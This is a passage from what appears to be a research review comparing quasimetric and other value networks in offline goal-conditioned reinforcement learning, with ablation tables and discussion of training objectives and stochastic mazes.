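Ke and colleagues found that removing the quasimetric network from CGCIVL greatly reduced success, especially on stitch data. This agrees with the worked example, in which the triangle inequality protects a stitched route from the penalty. But they only compared CGCIVL with and without the quasimetric network, so their experiment doesn't test whether another structured network would do as well.

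Kang and colleagues made that comparison by changing only LAVL's network. They tried two quasimetric networks, IQE and MRN, and one that forces the distance to be the same in both directions. The figures are success rates in percent over three training runs, for the best of three strengths of the penalty on changes in value.

| Network | Point, giant maze, stitch | Ant, giant maze, stitch | Humanoid, giant maze, stitch | One cube | Several objects |
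|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAVL's own | 91 | 78 | 80 | 79 | 87 |
| Quasimetric (IQE) | 45 | 78 | 80 | 34 | 26 |
| Quasimetric (MRN) | 29 | 73 | 75 | 35 | 31 |
| Same distance both ways | 46 | 77 | 83 | 40 | 14 |

The choice among these networks made little difference for the ant and the humanoid, but on the robot-arm tasks both quasimetric networks did much worse than LAVL's own network. Kang and colleagues conclude that a learned distance is useful but the quasimetric property isn't needed, and that strict constraints may make training harder.

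The symmetric network's results limit that conclusion. The network can't represent a one-way door, yet it scored highest in the humanoid maze. These mazes therefore don't test the main advantage of a quasimetric, which is that it can assign a short distance to a trip in one direction and a very long distance in the other.

The training objective matters as well as the network. Agents trained with the original quasimetric objective succeeded in only 5% of episodes with one cube. This objective also failed with a plain network, whereas GCIVL still learned with a quasimetric network. Kang and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to the objective and argue that bootstrapping is necessary for good results across tasks.

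*Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers et al., 2025) keeps the quasimetric network but combines it with contrastive learning. It reports better results on stitching tasks, where contrastive methods struggle, and in noisy environments with many variables, where earlier quasimetric methods struggle. These results suggest that the original objective caused some of the failures, and they conflict with the stronger claim that quasimetric networks are a poor choice.

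Myers and colleagues also say that their method, TMD, learns optimal distances in stochastic environments. In tests by Bae and colleagues, TMD succeeded in 82% of episodes in the ordinary large ant maze and 27% in the one with random teleporters. If a lucky trip makes a target look too close, the triangle inequality can't correct the error, because it only limits how long a distance may be.
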